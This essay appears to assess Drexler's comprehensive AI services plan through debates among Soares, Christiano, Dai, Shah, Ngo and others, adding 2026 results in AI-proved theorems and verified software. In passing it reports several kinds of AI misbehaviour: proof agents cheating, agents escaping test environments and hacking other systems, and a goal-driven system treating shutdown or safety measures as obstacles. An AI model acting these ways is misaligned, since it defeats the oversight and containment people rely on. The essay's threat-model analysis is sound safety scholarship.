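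Soares had complained that Drexler was bypassing the central problem. Dalrymple readily admitted to doing the same, if the central problem means building a system to which humanity could defer forever. He presented his proposal as a compromise for a world with little time. Another commenter defined the problem less ambitiously, as building a system that gains whatever new understanding an impressive task requires without killing anyone, and thought the proposal's first step would already require solving it. Dalrymple replied that the first step would mostly consolidate existing science, and that the ingenuity was needed in engineering.

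This is the most direct answer to Soares because it depends on the formal model rather than on the powerful component's goals. Dalrymple admits that unaided humans would find the model hard to build. A worldwide security system is harder to specify than a bridge because it has to work among people who can be bribed, frightened or fooled. A plan could pass every check while exploiting something the model left out.

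### Long tasks and wanting

By 2023 language models were impressive but didn't appear to want much, and people were asking when those who had expected agents would change their minds. Soares answered that the models were also poor at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that this was more or less the same fact as their not appearing to want much. Long projects keep running into obstacles, and a system that finishes one anyway has to notice each obstacle, get around it, and return to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about inner experience. We might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. He added, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. If the system is pursuing a different target,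 a person who tries to shut it down is another obstacle.

Paul Christiano thought Soares was using "want" in two senses. A system may be very good at saying which action would best achieve some result without wanting that result. It will be just as helpful if asked about a different one. If a prompt can change what a system "wants", people can control and test it, whereas the usual arguments about AI risk assume they can't. He said it was a "sleight of hand" to call such a system a wanter and then expect it to undermine safety tests.

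One of Soares's defenders replied that doing one thing without wanting another is different from doing it without wanting anything. Another commenter suggested considering the whole system rather than the model alone. A language model may have no goals, but a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step toward a target, and then takes that step, does keep returning to the target. This is the same arrangement as Shah's plan-maker and plan-executor, except that the goal belongs to the combined system.

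Christiano seems to be right on the logic. A system can persist toward a target that a user sets and can change and still be a service, and Drexler's plan could use a great deal of such persistence. Soares, however, is worried about training. If developers reward systems for finishing long projects whatever gets in the way, they are rewarding skill at removing obstacles, and some of those obstacles will be safety measures. Experiments are needed to determine how far that skill comes with a fixed target of the system's own.

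### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2021 Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, such as a system trained on theorems, perhaps with one part setting problems and another solving them. Yudkowsky did not rule it out. He thought a shallow mind might prove something mildly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, by memorizing a great many proof patterns and searching very widely. He also said he would switch to this research at once if a machine-readable proof of some theorem could save the world.

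AI is now far past "mildly". On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. Four days later OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* One is an algorithm for linear programming, which means finding the best solution under linear constraints. The other disproves a conjecture about how many edges one must follow to get between two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron.

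The systems behind these results don't look much like the one Ngo described. Alpöge worked with Claude, a general-purpose large language model, and an earlier advance on the same subject in August also came from a research version of Claude, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI credits an unnamed internal model and hasn't disclosed the model's instructions, its computing time or how much people steered it. OpenAI said that almost all of an earlier batch of 372 results in October came from one agent given one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the average cost of a result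 at very roughly $100 to $1,000, or about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

Ngo's guess that proving the Riemann hypothesis lies on the safe side of the line looks correct, since a model proved it and did nothing dangerous. Yudkowsky had allowed for a shallow theorem-prover, and he can say that Claude is one. In that case, shallow methods can do much more than his example suggested, and might do other things he thought required deep ones. If Claude's methods are deep, then a model with deep methods did not try to take over the world, at least at this level of ability. The results are weak evidence about what a stronger model would do, because a model too weak to succeed might not try.

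The evidence for Drexler's position is mixed. Each result fits his definition of a service, since the system took in a problem, produced a proof and stopped. But Anthropic got its proof from a model that can also write software and draft plans, so in that case "service" describes how people used the model, not what the model is. That breadth of ability is what Lethality 8 would lead one to expect. It also means that limits on a service have to come mostly from the authority and resources people give it, which is where Drexler now puts them. A system can still misbehave within a bounded mathematical task, as Google DeepMind's proof agents did when they cheated.

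Mathematical work by an untrusted system is also unusually easy to check. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, writes that the Riemann proof has passed several independent checks although nobody has a human-readable version. Alpöge's attempt to produce one exceeded 250,000 pages. Because the statement to prove is short and exact, people can rely on the theorem without understanding the proof or trusting Claude, just as Dalrymple would like them to rely on engineering. Yudkowsky told Ngo that science is more dangerous than theorem-proving partly because it requires hypotheses about the real world, and often experiments that act on it. A plan to stop hostile AI requires both, and there is no short, exact statement of what would count as success.

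None of these theorems stops anyone from building a dangerous AI, so Yudkowsky's question about what pivotal act would follow from them remains unanswered. The same skill at writing proofs could help produce the provably secure software that Drexler mentions as a defense against hacking, but such software is a small part of his plan.

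## Whether services could do the job in time

Even if services can be both superhuman and bounded, the defenders in Drexler's scenario still have to design, build and install a worldwide security system before any hostile superintelligent agent exists. The plan in Chapter 32 of his report depends on this unopposed preparation because its defenses need a large advantage in resources, and the defenders have to gain that advantage before a rival can compete for resources or sabotage the work.

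Drexler doesn't estimate how long the preparation would take. The design work might go quickly, but placing sensors and equipment in every country would probably take years. He argues only briefly that defenders would get this time. His reason is that automated research can produce very powerful services without producing an agent, so the services can come first.

### Dai's objection

In his 2019 exchange with Shah, Dai wrote that he didn't understand where the period of unopposed preparation would come from. On his reading of the chapter, Drexler had shown only that powerful services *can* precede agents. He asked why, once the services exist, someone wouldn't join a few of them into an AGI, or hire them to design one, as soon as possible. Agents would then arrive at almost the same time as the services, leaving the defenders no head start. Drexler argues in his report that nobody would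 have a compelling practical reason to build an agent. Dai replied that the chance to take over the world before the defenses were ready would be compelling enough for many people.

Shah offered two answers on Drexler's behalf. The first was that an agent would not be much more capable than the services around it, so building one quickly would not let anyone take over. Shah did not fully believe this, because he expected unified agents to outperform collections of services. Dai thought Drexler could not hold this view, because if agents were no stronger than services, the police and armies that deal with people using services could deal with agents too, and Drexler would not need a chapter on special preparations. Dai's argument goes a little too far, because where attack is easier than defense, an opponent of equal strength can still do terrible damage, so the preparations might still be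 necessary.

Shah's other answer was that long-term planning may be unusually hard to build. The techniques of the time all produced systems that optimized over a limited period, and he saw no clear way to make them plan over the very long term. He could imagine one exception, which was that powerful reinforcement learning in a very complex environment might produce a long-term planner if nothing else did well there. Dai replied that nobody knew how to build many of the other services in Drexler's model either, and asked why the breakthrough in long-term planning should come last. Dai also read chapter 27 as including strategic planners among the services, which would mean that anyone building an agent already had the most important part.

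Dai then asked which parts of the report argued for a delay, and Shah listed six sections. Dai found that they mostly argue that AGI won't come before comprehensive services, which doesn't show that it will come after them. The one exception was in chapter 13, where Drexler says that the abilities of an AGI have to be integrated into a single, autonomous, self-modifying agent. Dai didn't see why that would add much work, since someone could connect a plan-maker to a plan-executor and give them internet access. Shah thought Drexler would not call the result an AGI agent, because nobody had trained the whole system toward one goal. He is probably right about the term, but the defenders would have to stop such a system either way.

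Shah agreed that timing was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone. Peter McCluskey, a more sympathetic reader, said the plan also assumes that relatively responsible organizations will have comprehensive services well before anyone else has an equally powerful AI. He found this plausible but thought it was one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

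In a separate discussion, Dai raised the possibility that dangerous services will come before protective ones. Many services that increase risk only need to solve technical problems, whereas many that reduce it need broad judgment, for example about how a new technology will disrupt society. A world of services might then be unsafe before anyone builds an agent. Dai also expected it to be hard to limit access to the simpler services that people could combine to build the rest.

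Drexler expects AGI to arrive unless someone actively prevents it, and he grants that services make it easier to build. Defenders therefore need time to build a system that can restrain agents, and to get that time they may already have to restrain the people building agents. A few leading developers could try to gain that time by keeping the most capable services to themselves for a while. McCluskey read chapter 27 as suggesting something like this, with senior decision-makers controlling access to strategic planning. But this works only while the leaders stay ahead and all keep to the arrangement, and Yudkowsky's rough guess is that five other groups catch up within two years.

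Soares made a related objection in 2022 that was more about speed than motive. He understood Drexler to hope that people with narrow AI could end the period of danger before AGI arrived. He expected systems that weren't kept narrow to start "snowballing" and "end the world" before people with narrow services could save it. Dai's scenario requires somebody who wants power, while Soares's requires only a laboratory that builds general systems because they work better. Soares gave no timetable, which matters because defenders could use each generation of AI to prepare for the next if the snowballing took several years, but could build little if it took a few weeks.

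### Whether people would want agents

Drexler answers Dai's question about motive in chapter 12, "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He argues that buyers care about what an AI system does for them, how reliably it does it and what it costs. He accepts that curiosity and old ambitions will lead some people to build humanlike agents anyway, but he thinks that military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare do not require them.

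Richard Ngo, who had talked with Drexler several times before the report came out, doubted from the start that services could do the job in time. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) expected services to replace people in most difficult intellectual jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. He also thought many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. He also noted that networks trained on a task as a whole were already beating systems whose parts humans had specified.

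Ngo expected efficiency to push people out of the process as well. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Ngo did not think global coordination could reliably prevent it, because people are generally bad at coordinating.

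By 2023, critics could point to more specific sources of demand for agents. One argued that in a conflict, a unified agent can react faster than a system that waits for people to choose among plans. The same critic observed that someone who wants more money would pay a lot for a machine that earns it without supervision, even if the productive economy does not need one.

Whether Drexler's forecast has held up depends on what he meant by an agent. Chapter 12 allows for "stable agent services", and the AGI agent he thought unnecessary is a self-modifying system that pursues its own goals in the world. Companies don't advertise anything like that in late 2026, but they sell general models that work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Customers want systems that can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision.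 This leaves less time for Drexler's plan, because a person who wants a dangerous agent can start from a commercial product and change its instructions and permissions.

### Foundation models

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler had missed the importance of foundation models, which are large general models that developers train once and adapt cheaply to many tasks. He still agreed with much of the report, but he had read it as describing a future in which developers train a separate model for each task and automation spreads gradually from cheap tasks to expensive ones.

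He illustrated the difference with invented prices. Suppose automating each task separately costs $1 trillion. Ten tasks then cost $10 trillion, and companies will automate them slowly. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion, so the economy goes quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything.

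This matters for unopposed preparation, although Barnett was writing about the economy. If abilities arrive together in one general model, defenders can't count on having the useful ones before the dangerous ones. He also expected that only a few firms would be able to afford the best models. He thought this would spread a flaw in one model to everything built on it, but would also leave governments with fewer developers to control.

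Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, thought Barnett was giving Drexler too much credit because events had moved toward Yudkowsky's picture of one unified AI. He said copies of GPT-4 shared the same memories and nearly the same values, and he saw no sign of them forming rival factions. In his view, the field had produced "three big labs with three big foundation models" rather than the modular world of many services that Drexler had described. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service and that its copies were not plotting together toward any long-term goal. Kokotajlo answered that this had more to do with how OpenAI sold the model than with its nature. He expected danger from larger language models that people built into programs that could act autonomously and allowed to keep learning, and he suggested checking the trend again in two years.

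More than three years later, Kokotajlo looks right about the move toward agents and the importance of a few general models. His claim about factions looks less secure, since some of the agents in Google DeepMind's swarm cheated while others tried to stop them. A company can also give copies of the same model different jobs, such as having one write code and another find faults in it.

When Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, he thought its abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, and now saw that one general model could provide many of them. He thought this made specialization easier, because developers could adapt the model with further training or a prompt. But he conceded that general agents might be more directly accessible than he had thought, and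 that people would probably build them. He wrote that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that AGI agents are more complex than services.

That argument, from chapter 13, was the only one Dai had found for expecting agents to come later. Drexler's concession therefore weakens the case for unopposed preparation more than the rest of his model. His 2023 review left out chapters 26 to 37, including the one on security, so he did not explain there how the plan would work with a shorter delay or none.

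Drexler has since put more weight on acting late and fast. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which synthesizes two years of essays, observes that multi-component systems have become dominant and that "agentic" workflows mostly organize work on particular tasks. It then proposes a "late pivot" to defense. While governments still compete, analysts can work out verification methods and plans for defensive systems, and leaders can adopt them once the pressure becomes great enough. Countries could then deploy defenses rapidly because AI will speed up design and production. Drexler also hopes governments will become more willing to cooperate when nobody can be confident of winning an AI race and everyone stands to gain from enormous growth.

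The late pivot is more realistic than a plan that needs everyone's agreement now, and some of the preparation requires few resources. But faster production also helps attackers. The leaders would still have to change course before a hostile agent became powerful, and a government that waits for unmistakable evidence of danger may get it too late to do so.

### A test in software security

Computer security is the part of Drexler's plan for which there is now some practical evidence. His example of provably unhackable software was seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Its developers proved that the code meets its specification. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change the economics of such proofs. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code, or roughly half a working day per line. At that rate, a 50,000-line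 program would take about 115 person-years, which explains why hardly anyone did such proofs.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library. If each library had taken as much effort as seL4, the whole set would have taken 2,460 person-years.

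That comparison makes Claude's work look more impressive than it is, because the new proofs establish much less than the seL4 proof does. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties in the libraries' compiled code, the form that a processor runs. For example, they show that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V, one family of chips, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. An ordinary test would try only some of those inputs. The proofs don't cover longer inputs or parts of the library that the test programs never use. They also don't show that the library does its job correctly, since a program with no memory errors can still let in a user with the wrong password.

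The project is still a good example of what Drexler had in mind. Claude had a bounded task and, as with the Riemann proof, nobody had to trust it. Kleppmann points out that the proof checker is a small, verified program, so it hardly matters if the model sometimes writes nonsense. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and patched some of them before completing the proof.

Attackers were using AI over the same months. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that on November 3 Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that people could now discover and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a once unimaginable scale. Horne also said AI was helping defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever, and noted that Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand in the previous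 month. Officials said at the time that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining widely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which hurt organizations that had neglected basic precautions, but they gave a typical attacker no new capability, and none of the weaknesses exploited was new. On December 1 the agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the leading models had changed the risks for every organization.

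These attacks support part of Dai's objection. People connected a general model to a framework that lets it act, and had a working attack agent without any conceptual breakthrough. The agent is far weaker than the one Dai feared, but they built it as soon as the parts were cheap. Security professionals originally developed such frameworks for red teaming. Drexler's design contest would produce much more powerful tools of this kind, and his defenders would have to keep them from leaking.

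Some of the trouble came from the leading laboratories. In December 2026 Reuters, following a Bloomberg report, wrote that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Anthropic had failed to contain some of the agents it was testing during the same period in which it was helping to secure software.

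This period may still count as unopposed by Drexler's definition, since none of these attackers is a hostile superintelligent agent. The defenders face plenty of opposition in the ordinary sense, but it hasn't stopped them, and they may not need an entirely quiet period to secure software. A valid proof rules out a class of errors in a piece of code until someone changes the code, while an attacker has to keep finding new flaws. Getting secure software into use is the slow part, since many organizations have not fixed even well-known weaknesses.

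Even completely secure software would not meet the demand in Lethality 5 that somebody stop the careless laboratory from destroying the world, because a laboratory can train a dangerous AI on its own computers without breaking into anyone else's. Secure software would make it harder for others to steal an advanced model and for an escaped AI to take over computers around the world, but it would also protect the careless laboratory from anyone trying to shut down its project by hacking. Drexler would settle for limiting what the finished AI could do, which would also require defenses against an AI that rents its computers legally, persuades people to help it, or orders a pathogen from a laboratory.
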